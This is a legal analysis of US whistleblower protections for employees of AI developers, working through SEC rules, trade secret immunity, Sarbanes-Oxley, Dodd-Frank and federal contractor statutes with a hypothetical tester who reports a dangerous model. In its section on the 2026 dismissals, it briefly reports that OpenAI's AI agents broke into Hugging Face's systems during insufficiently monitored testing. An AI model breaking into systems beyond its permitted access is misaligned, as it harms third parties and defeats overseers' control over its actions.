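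*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online forum post, argues that the agreements kept hundreds of former employees from criticizing the company and notes that few had publicly confirmed their release. This is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise to release them, since former employees who are free to speak have no duty to announce it.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

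The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a rule against contracts that discourage whistleblowing. In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, and in July the press obtained their lawyers' letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. According to Whistleblower Network News, they objected that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands* reported that they also alleged OpenAI had kept staff from alerting the authorities to risks and had made them waive their federal right to whistleblower awards. They wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

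SEC Rule 21F-17(a), adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC also treats restrictive wording in an agreement as an impediment, even if no one enforces it or threatens to.

In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering contractor KBR $130,000 over a form for witnesses in internal investigations. Under the form, witnesses could be disciplined for discussing the matter without the legal department's permission. The SEC imposed the fine even though KBR corrected the wording and the SEC knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from coming forward and no attempt by KBR to enforce it.

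This approach makes sense because if the SEC had to wait for a company to enforce its contract, it would see only the few employees who spoke anyway and miss those who complied. The rule also applies to companies with no publicly traded shares, so being private would not have exempted OpenAI. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards.

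The rule would do less for the tester because it protects only contact with the SEC about securities violations, and a company can release a dangerous model without misleading investors. Enforcement is also up to the SEC, so the rule alone gives the tester no claim for a lost job.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1, concerned that the agreements might be stifling disclosures to regulators. More than two years later, no outcome of the complaint appears to be public.

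### Trade secrets and lawful dangers

Even an employee who has signed nothing has to reckon with trade secret law. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Wrongfully disclosing one can lead to a lawsuit or criminal charges. Since the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, however, a whistleblower has been immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if the disclosure meets two conditions, which the Institute for Law & AI quotes:

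1. The person makes it "in confidence" to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to an attorney.
2. The person makes it "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

The tester can meet the first condition by reporting to a federal agency in confidence. The second is harder to meet, because releasing the model broke no known law. But the violation need only be suspected, so the immunity could apply if the tester honestly suspected that the company had lied to investors or a government customer about its test results, even if that suspicion proved wrong. A tester who tells the agency that the release is legal but dangerous has no clear claim to immunity.

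The tester could try leaving out the secret test data and warning only that the model helps with mass-casualty attacks. The company might still argue that this result is itself a trade secret, and an agency can do little with a warning it cannot check. The evaluator, as a federal employee, could take the data to the Special Counsel.

The immunity also doesn't stop the company from firing the tester for making the report, because it covers only liability for disclosing the secret. The Act requires employers to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with their staff. But an employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement loses only the right to claim punitive damages and attorney's fees if it later sues that employee over a trade secret.

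There are good reasons to keep some limit on which disclosures the law protects. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if every disclosure about advanced models were protected, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help others reproduce it. These are strong reasons not to protect disclosure to the public or a competitor, but much weaker reasons not to protect a confidential report to the government. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of dangers that break no law and leave the first condition unchanged.

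### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of the AI lab Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient, they wrote, because these "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

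Five former OpenAI employees signed the letter by name: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other named signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six more people from OpenAI, four of them current employees, signed anonymously. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* (2024). The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

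The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate against critics by interfering with their vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. They would let current and former employees raise such concerns with the same bodies or the public, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
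4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle goes furthest, but once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees would have to try it before going public. The WPA sets no such condition for federal employees.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the signatories for offering few details of the recklessness they alleged. That is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI, though people still bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have supplied many. OpenAI told Android Authority that it already had an anonymous integrity hotline and a board-level safety committee (*AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection*, 2024). It also worried that disclosures could put its technology in the hands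 of "bad actors".

The signatories addressed companies, which can usually rewrite their own policies. The pending federal bills would bar employers from making people waive their whistleblower rights.

### What the companies have published since

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the policy was general, offered few specific guarantees, and sent reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. In January 2026 OpenAI published a revised version, which it says protects employees' rights to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy (OpenAI, 2026).

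Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had also used some confidential non-disparagement agreements. McCandlish, a cofounder, wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic has since published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, calls this a partial policy. It found the legal basis for the promised protection unclear and could not tell how far the policy covered outside research partners.

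AIWI also tracks six developers in *AI Companies*, which lists only OpenAI as having made its full whistleblowing policy and system public. None of the six publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter to AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. According to The Information, OpenAI and Anthropic have both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did, however, openly support California's SB 53.

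A policy also helps only those who know about it. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One person said that asking about the procedures "feels uncomfortable". AIWI campaigns on the issue and gives no sample size, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

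A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University may eventually give a better answer. The anonymous online survey is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers reporting channels, barriers to speaking up and how companies assess concerns. Because it does not verify identities, it includes questions about industry details that outsiders would probably get wrong. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results or sample size appear to be public yet. People who choose to answer a survey about whistleblowing may also not be typical of their colleagues.

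### The dismissals of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him in his exit call of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

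OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that their chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had disappearing messages turned on.

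The public record doesn't settle who is right, but the three probably have no whistleblower claim either way. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety groups and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. The "Right to Warn" signatories, by contrast, wanted employees to be able to approach an independent expert organization as long as trade secrets stayed protected.

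On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Citing the *New York Times*, they wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. If this account is accurate, the employees raised the danger internally, as company policies encourage, but their warning did not prevent the break-in.

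## Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank, which tie protection to securities law

The two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives, who could have acted, about poor monitoring, but federal law protects a warning like theirs only if it concerns something a statute lists. For employees of companies that raise money from investors, the most useful lists are in two securities laws, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Their remedies are better than the WPA's in some respects, but neither law covers danger to the public as such.

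### The reports that section 806 covers

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a covered company to fire, demote, suspend, threaten, harass or otherwise discriminate against an employee for reporting certain kinds of misconduct. Under the text in OSHA's *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the employee must reasonably believe that the conduct violates one of the following:

- the federal statutes on mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud or securities fraud
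- any rule or regulation of the SEC
- any federal law on fraud against shareholders

This list is broader than it looks because it includes wire fraud, which covers almost any scheme to get money by sending lies electronically. In 2011 the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals within the department, held in *Sylvester v. Parexel* that the fraud need not be aimed at shareholders, although some courts have been stricter. An employee who reported that a company had emailed false test results to a customer to win a contract might therefore qualify for protection, even if no investor lost anything.

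The report can go to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. Journalists are not on the list, and in 2011 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled against two Boeing auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. Under the WPA, a federal employee could have made a similar disclosure to the press.

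### Which AI companies are covered

Section 806 applies to companies, mostly publicly traded ones, that have registered a class of securities with the SEC or must file regular reports with it. It also applies to any subsidiary whose finances appear in such a company's consolidated accounts.

Two stock market listings in 2026 brought many more AI researchers under the law. The rocket company SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, priced its shares for public sale on June 11, according to Texas Public Radio's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, has been public for years, as have Microsoft and Meta.

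OpenAI is now the only one of the six developers in AIWI's survey that is not part of a publicly traded company. It confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June 2026, but a draft does not make it a covered company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported the delay on December 1. An Anthropic researcher fired in October 2026 for reporting fraud would probably have had no section 806 claim, while one fired in December would have one. An OpenAI researcher would probably have no such claim until OpenAI becomes a covered company.

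Federal appeals courts have held that section 806 does not apply to employment abroad, which means that much of Google DeepMind's London staff probably has no protection under it.

The Supreme Court extended the law to some employees of private companies in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed Fidelity's mutual funds. The statute covered the funds, but they, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. Lawson had raised concerns about how the firms accounted for costs, and Zang about errors in a draft filing to the SEC. The Court held 6–3 that section 806 protects employees of a public company's private contractors. Without that protection, hardly anyone who worked on mutual funds could have reported fraud safely.

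Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority's reading would let a babysitter bring a federal case against a parent who happened to work at Walmart. The majority considered several limits on the ruling but did not settle on one. Lower courts have since been wary of extending the ruling to contractors' employees whose reports have little to do with fraud by or for the public company.

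For AI, the ruling matters most to outside evaluators, who test a developer's models before release. If a publicly traded developer hires a private testing firm, and an employee of that firm reports that the developer lied to investors about the results, the firm cannot legally fire the employee for reporting it. However, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators often work under partnerships with developers instead of paid contracts. It is unclear whether an unpaid partner counts as a contractor under section 806.

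An OpenAI employee could also try to use *Lawson* by arguing that OpenAI is a contractor of a public company, since it supplies technology to Microsoft, and that the fraud affected Microsoft's shareholders. No court appears to have accepted such an argument from an employee of an AI company. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is unlikely to help by itself, because companies do not normally consolidate the accounts of a business in which they hold a minority share. The stake was roughly 27 percent after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

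### From the Labor Department to a jury

The employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it. OSHA investigates, and if either side objects to the findings, an administrative law judge holds a completely new hearing. The Administrative Review Board and then a federal appeals court can review the case after that (OSHA, 2015). When investigators find for the employee, they can order the company to take the employee back while it appeals.

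If 180 days pass without a final decision, the kick-out provision lets an employee who has not delayed the case in bad faith start over in federal district court and have a jury decide. Few contested cases are likely to get through an investigation, a hearing and an appeal in that time, so most employees who want a jury can have one if they are willing to wait.

An employee who wins gets the job back with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. Courts have also allowed damages for emotional distress. For AI employees, the largest loss may be equity that had not vested when they were fired, and Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on this as unsettled.

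The company cannot use a contract to take these rights away. The statute also voids any predispute arbitration clause that would cover a section 806 claim. Such a clause is agreed before any dispute and sends later claims to private arbitration instead of court.

### Murray v. UBS and the employer's motive

Section 806 uses the same two-part test as the WPA, starting with whether the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against the employee. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court considered what the employee has to prove about the employer's state of mind.

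Trevor Murray wrote research on bonds backed by commercial mortgages for clients of the Swiss bank UBS. SEC rules required his research to be independent of the bank's traders. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told a supervisor that two traders were pressing him to write reports that supported their business strategies. UBS fired him about a month after the second complaint. A jury awarded him $903,300, but the Second Circuit appeals court in New York threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray needed to prove "retaliatory intent."

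The Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 on February 8, 2024, according to SCOTUSblog. An employee must prove that the report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer acted out of hostility or prejudice. An employer can break the law even if it moved a whistleblower because it sincerely thought the person would be happier elsewhere. Managers at an AI company might honestly believe that someone who keeps raising concerns is slowing down a release or no longer fits the team, but their good intentions are not a defense if those concerns were protected disclosures.

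On February 10, 2025, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), so he still did not get his money. This time the reason was that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority held that the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. In its example, a company has already decided to fire someone for other reasons but consults a lawyer first because the person is a whistleblower. The whistleblowing then affects how the dismissal happens without contributing to it. One of the three judges dissented.

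The example is reasonable, but it is less clear that the old wording misled anyone. Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025), counted eight other appeals courts that used the looser definition. The Second Circuit answered that only three of the cases Murray cited were about Sarbanes-Oxley, and that all three borrowed the definition from a WPA case. It noted that the WPA expressly lets employees prove the link through knowledge and timing. Because the Supreme Court declined to settle the matter, an AI employee in New York must now meet a stricter test than a federal employee. One in San Francisco may still benefit from the looser definition, which the Ninth Circuit has used under a similar railroad law.

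The 2025 ruling also freed UBS from paying $1.77 million for legal bills, nearly twice the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026) reports that UBS and Murray reached a settlement in principle in March 2026. Murray had lost his job 14 years earlier and had won unanimously at the Supreme Court.

### Dodd-Frank's awards and the need to tell the SEC

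Dodd-Frank added a financial reward. The SEC pays people who voluntarily give it original information that leads to a case in which it collects more than $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, according to PolicyRisk's *Securities whistleblower incentives and protection*. Information is original if the person found it out or worked it out independently and the SEC did not already know it. A person can get an award without having suffered retaliation or working for the company. The SEC announced its largest award, nearly $279 million, in May 2023.

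The SEC's rules usually require employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit to report internally and then wait 120 days before their information can earn an award. An AI company might argue that this requirement covers its safety testers, although measuring what a model can do is very different from auditing accounts.

Dodd-Frank also created a separate retaliation claim that is in some ways more generous than section 806, with double back pay, a much longer deadline and a direct route to federal court. It applies to employers generally, including private companies. But it protects only a "whistleblower", which the U.S. Code's *Securities whistleblower incentives and protection* defines narrowly as someone who gives the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws.

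Paul Somers lost his case because of that definition. He was a vice president at Digital Realty, which fired him after he told senior managers about suspected securities violations. He had not told the SEC, and he missed the deadline for a section 806 complaint. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could not use Dodd-Frank's retaliation provision.

The federal government had supported Somers, arguing that such a reading would leave out auditors and lawyers who must raise problems internally first. The Court replied that Congress had written the definition to encourage people to go to the SEC. Once they have, Dodd-Frank also protects them against retaliation for an internal report. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2020, the employee must have contacted the agency in writing before the retaliation.

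| | Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley | Dodd-Frank retaliation claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Public companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Employers generally, public or private |
| Recipient of the report | Supervisor, federal agency or Congress | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation |
| Time limit | 180 days | Six years, or three from discovering the key facts, with a maximum of ten |
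| Where the claim starts | Labor Department | Federal court |
| Back pay | Single, with interest | Double, with interest |
| Arbitration clauses | Void | Appeals courts have enforced them |

Under the ruling, Dodd-Frank does not protect employees who have reported only to their employer, which is what most do first. A researcher at a private AI company who discovers false test results in a presentation to investors will probably tell a manager. If the company fires the researcher the next morning, the researcher has no claim under Dodd-Frank, and section 806 does not cover the company. The researcher would have had a Dodd-Frank claim if they had emailed the SEC the night before. At a listed company, section 806 would protect the internal report, provided that the researcher filed a complaint about the firing within 180 days.

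### The consumer finance bureau's withdrawn circular

Another part of Dodd-Frank, section 1057 of the Consumer Financial Protection Act, protects employees of companies that provide consumer financial products such as loans. In July 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces consumer finance law, warned in a circular that companies could violate section 1057 by threatening to sue or discipline employees under a broad confidentiality agreement, if the employees might reasonably think the agreement stopped them from reporting to the government.

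The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. A year later, Senator Peter Welch of Vermont tried to reverse the withdrawal with a resolution under the law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. The Senate refused by voice vote to take it up on May 13, 2026, which left no record of how each senator voted. "I don't know why the Trump administration rescinded that rule," Welch had told his colleagues, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Congressional Disapproval Under Chapter 8 of Title 5* (2026).

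Section 1057 remains in force, so an employee can still argue that a broad agreement violates it, but no longer has a clear statement from the regulator to show an employer. Few AI developers offer consumer loans, and the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which is separate from the circular, is more relevant to most of their staff.

### How complaints have fared

Gitau and colleagues recount that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of roughly the first 1,600 complaints under section 806, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy, who had written the provision, protested that they had not intended this. In 2010 Congress used Dodd-Frank to extend section 806 to consolidated subsidiaries. It also lengthened the filing deadline from 90 to 180 days, guaranteed jury trials and banned predispute arbitration clauses.

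*Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by law professor Richard Moberly, examined decisions from the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley. Employees won 3.6 percent of the cases that OSHA investigated and 6.5 percent of those that went on to an administrative law judge. Moberly found that officials had read the statute narrowly and sometimes misapplied the burden of proof, so weak complaints alone could not explain the low win rates.

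The investigations were also poor. The Labor Department's inspector general examined cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, section 11(c) and a trucking law for the year to October 2009. About 80 percent of the investigations failed to meet at least one of eight basic requirements, and investigators found merit in only 2 percent of cases, according to Safety+Health's *OIG report criticizes OSHA’s whistleblower program*.

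The 2010 amendments did not make findings in the employee's favor common. OSHA reports 803 determinations on Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in the fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 466 | 58% |
| Settled | 156 | 19% |
| Taken to federal court under the kick-out provision | 89 | 11% |
| Withdrawn | 83 | 10% |
| Found to have merit | 9 | 1% |

Nine findings of merit in six years is very few, but counting settlements, about 21 percent of complaints had what OSHA classes as a positive outcome. Some employees who went to court may also have won there, and those whose complaints investigators dismissed could still ask for a hearing. By the same measure, about 27 percent of complaints under section 11(c) succeeded, even though that law gives employees fewer rights. This may be partly because people with strong Sarbanes-Oxley cases and good lawyers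 prefer a jury trial. The figures do not include the size of the settlements.

The average age of OSHA's pending whistleblower investigations, under all its statutes, fell from more than 180 days to 151 in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Labor. But the department's 2027 budget request proposes moving Sarbanes-Oxley and 23 other laws from OSHA to a new Office of Civil Rights. The department says complaints under these 24 laws make up about 30 percent of the total and slow OSHA down, and that moving them would let the agency concentrate on workplace safety.

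Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) quotes Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, who predicted that cases sent to a smaller office with less money "are going to rot". Miller is a partisan critic, but his concern is reasonable because the new office would also take over leftover work on discrimination by federal contractors. The kick-out provision would limit the harm to employees who can afford to go to court.

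### The tester's report of danger

The tester in the hypothetical case reported a dangerous model to a federal agency. Because the company is privately held, section 806 probably does not apply. Dodd-Frank does not apply either, because the tester did not report a securities violation to the SEC.

The result would probably be the same if the company were listed on the Nasdaq. Section 806 would then cover the tester's employer, and it allows reports to a federal regulatory agency, but the tester would still need to have reported something that looked like fraud or a breach of an SEC rule. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by whistleblower lawyers, likewise suggests that Sarbanes-Oxley may protect staff of public companies with AI products only if they report violations of this kind.

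A danger this serious matters to shareholders, since an attack could expose the company to ruinous lawsuits, but a risk to shareholders is not in itself a fraud on them. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company's silence can support a claim under the SEC's main rule against misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

### The tester's report that investors were deceived

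Suppose instead that the company had told investors that its model gave no meaningful help with weapons in its own tests, and that the tester knew this was false. Federal rules against securities fraud apply to private sales of shares as well as to trading on an exchange. In 2018, the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology. Private AI companies also raise very large sums by selling shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, as SmartAsset notes, and is now seeking up to $20 billion more.

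If the tester wrote to the SEC about the false statement before the company retaliated, Dodd-Frank would provide a claim for reinstatement and double back pay, even though the company is private. The tester might also receive an award if the SEC brought a successful case. The Defend Trade Secrets Act could also give the tester immunity for disclosing the test data. However, a signed arbitration clause could keep the retaliation claim from reaching a jury.

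At a listed company, the tester could also rely on section 806, and telling a supervisor would be enough. Listed companies also make many more statements that could be false, because they must publish quarterly and annual reports.

Not every statement about safety can support a claim. On the day Anthropic listed, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). If an employee later thought a release was rushed, the company could answer that the promise was a statement of intention and that its leaders were confident. To call the promise fraud, the employee would need grounds to believe that Amodei did not mean it when he made it. A false statement about a particular test result would be much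 easier to challenge, and more likely to matter to an investor deciding whether to buy.

The tester's protection therefore depends on what the company told investors, and a careful company can say very little. It could also warn investors clearly that the new model might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. It would then have deceived nobody, and the tester would again have only a public danger to report.

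## Employees of federal contractors

Two statutes give employees of federal contractors much of the protection that the WPA gives federal staff. The civilian law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, covers contractors of most agencies, and the defense law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers those of the Defense Department and NASA. Both use the WPA's phrase "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so a tester who can report only a public danger, and no fraud, may still have a federal claim if the company sells to the government.

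The defense law dates from 1986. Congress added the civilian one in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in 2016.

### What an employee may report, and to whom

The two laws protect employees of contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, as well as people who work for the government under personal services contracts. As U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information* (2016) sets out, an employer may not fire, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee who reports any of five things on the basis of a reasonable belief:

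- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant
- gross waste of federal money
- abuse of authority in connection with a federal contract or grant
- a breach of a law, rule or regulation, if it concerns such a contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Four of these items concern federal contracts or federal money. A federal employee can report a violation of any law, but a contractor's employee can report only a violation related to a contract or grant. The item on danger has no such limit. The defense law puts it in its own subparagraph, and *3.903 Policy*, part of the federal purchasing regulation, also lists it separately.

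The list of people and bodies to whom employees can report misconduct is shorter than the WPA's and leaves out journalists. Employees can go to a member or committee of Congress, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit agency), the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency, or a court or grand jury. They can also tell a federal employee who oversees the contract, or someone at the company whose responsibilities include investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. That last category probably includes executives but might not include team leaders.

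The tester in the hypothetical case reported to "a federal agency", and whether that report counts depends on who received it. An email to an inspector general would count, but the same email to staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, would count only if they managed a contract or grant with the company.

Neither law includes the WPA's extra burden for disclosures made as part of an employee's job, so the tester might have an easier case than the evaluator. But Congress overrode *Willis* only for federal employees, so the company could still rely on that ruling to argue that a routine test report is not a "disclosure."

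### The inspector general and the route to court

An employee has three years to complain to the inspector general of the agency involved, compared with 180 days under section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, alleges nothing the law forbids, or repeats a case the employee has already brought elsewhere. The findings are due within 180 days, and the employee can agree to an extension of up to 180 more.

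The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. The agency can order the company to reinstate the employee, with back pay and other compensation, and to pay the employee's legal costs. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order.

Under this procedure, the agency that decides the complaint is also the company's customer. A defense secretary who wants to quickly deploy a company's model on military networks has little reason to welcome a finding against that company. But if the agency denies relief, or issues no order within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can start over in federal district court and ask for a jury.

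The WPA's burdens of proof apply in both settings. The tester could therefore rely on the six weeks between the report and the dismissal, and the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the tester anyway. This may help in New York, where employees with Sarbanes-Oxley claims face a stricter test.

No "agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment" can waive these rights, so exit papers like OpenAI's could not have removed them. But the statute doesn't mention arbitration, so a company could argue that an arbitration clause changes only where the claim is heard and leaves the right intact.

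Employees can also normally bring the claim only against their own employer. Barry Angeline trained staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, in Puerto Rico, at the bottom of a chain of three contractors. He complained to Congress about mismanagement, and to an inspector general about a FEMA employee who wanted the answers to an exam in advance. After losing his place on the project, he sued the company at the top of the chain. The judge in FindLaw's *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* refused to let employees of one contractor sue any other contractor, but let the case continue because the top company might have had authority over him similar to an employer's.

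AI testing could produce the same problem. If a developer with a Pentagon contract hires a testing firm as a subcontractor, the firm cannot legally fire an employee for reporting a danger. But if the developer has that employee taken off the project, the employee may have trouble suing the developer. An outside evaluator whose employer has no government contract, subcontract or grant is not covered.

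### Which AI companies hold federal contracts

In 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026 it announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the AI developer Reflection.

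Anthropic was not among them. Early in the year, it had a dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on military use of its Claude models, particularly for some kinds of surveillance and warfare. An Anthropic tester could use the defense law only by showing that the 2025 contract was still in force or that the company was a subcontractor on another company's contract. Employees can thus lose whistleblower protection because of a dispute between their employer and a customer, and they may not know they have lost it.

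It is also not certain that every Pentagon deal counts as a contract. The department often pays for research and prototypes through "other transactions", and it described OpenAI's 2025 award as one. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority* explains that these are legally binding contracts, but that officials call them agreements to distinguish them from ordinary procurement contracts. According to a primer on the website of the federal health research agency ARPA-H (2024), the Government Accountability Office found that such deals at NASA were not procurement contracts.

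That finding was about whether the office could review the awards, so it doesn't determine who is a contractor under whistleblower law. The defense law defines a contract as one "awarded by the head of an agency", without the word "procurement". An employee has a fair argument that a binding $200 million agreement counts as a contract, but the company would have a serious counterargument.

### Two testers and one model

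Suppose a developer with an ordinary Defense Department contract delivers a model to the department and also releases it to consumers. One tester works on the department's version and another on the consumer release. Both find that the model gives substantial help with a mass-casualty attack and report this to the department's inspector general, and the company fires them.

The Pentagon tester has the simpler case, because the law covers the tester's employer and the danger comes from the product the government is buying. If the company also broke its contract rules by hiding the test results, the tester could report that as a violation.

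The consumer tester has no contract violation to report and must rely on the danger alone. Read literally, the statute protects this tester too. It covers "an employee of a contractor", whether or not that employee works on the contract, and it does not require the danger to be related to the government's purchase.

The company would answer that this reading is too broad. It would say that every other item on the list concerns federal contracts or money, and that it would be odd if buying some software gave the Pentagon's inspector general a say in the dismissal of any Google employee who reports a danger to the public. The judge in Angeline's case rejected a broad reading partly because nothing in the text would have limited it. The civilian law sends complaints to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", and the company could also argue that no agency is involved in a consumer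 release.

The consumer tester has the stronger argument. Congress wrote a link to contracts or federal funds into each of the other items but not this one, and drawing the line at employers that take public money is not absurd. But no court appears to have decided such a case for an AI company, so a tester deciding whether to speak could not be sure of winning. Either tester would also have to show that the danger is specific, which is as hard here as under the WPA.

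The Pentagon tester is worse off than the consumer tester if the work is for an intelligence agency. Both laws exclude disclosures by an intelligence agency's contractors if the information relates to the agency's activities or the employee discovered it while working for the agency. A tester who found the danger while adapting the model for the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, would lose the protection of section 4701. The consumer tester, who learned of the same danger from an ordinary test, would probably avoid the exclusion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Contractor and Grantee Whistleblowing* notes that separate laws cover intelligence contractors.

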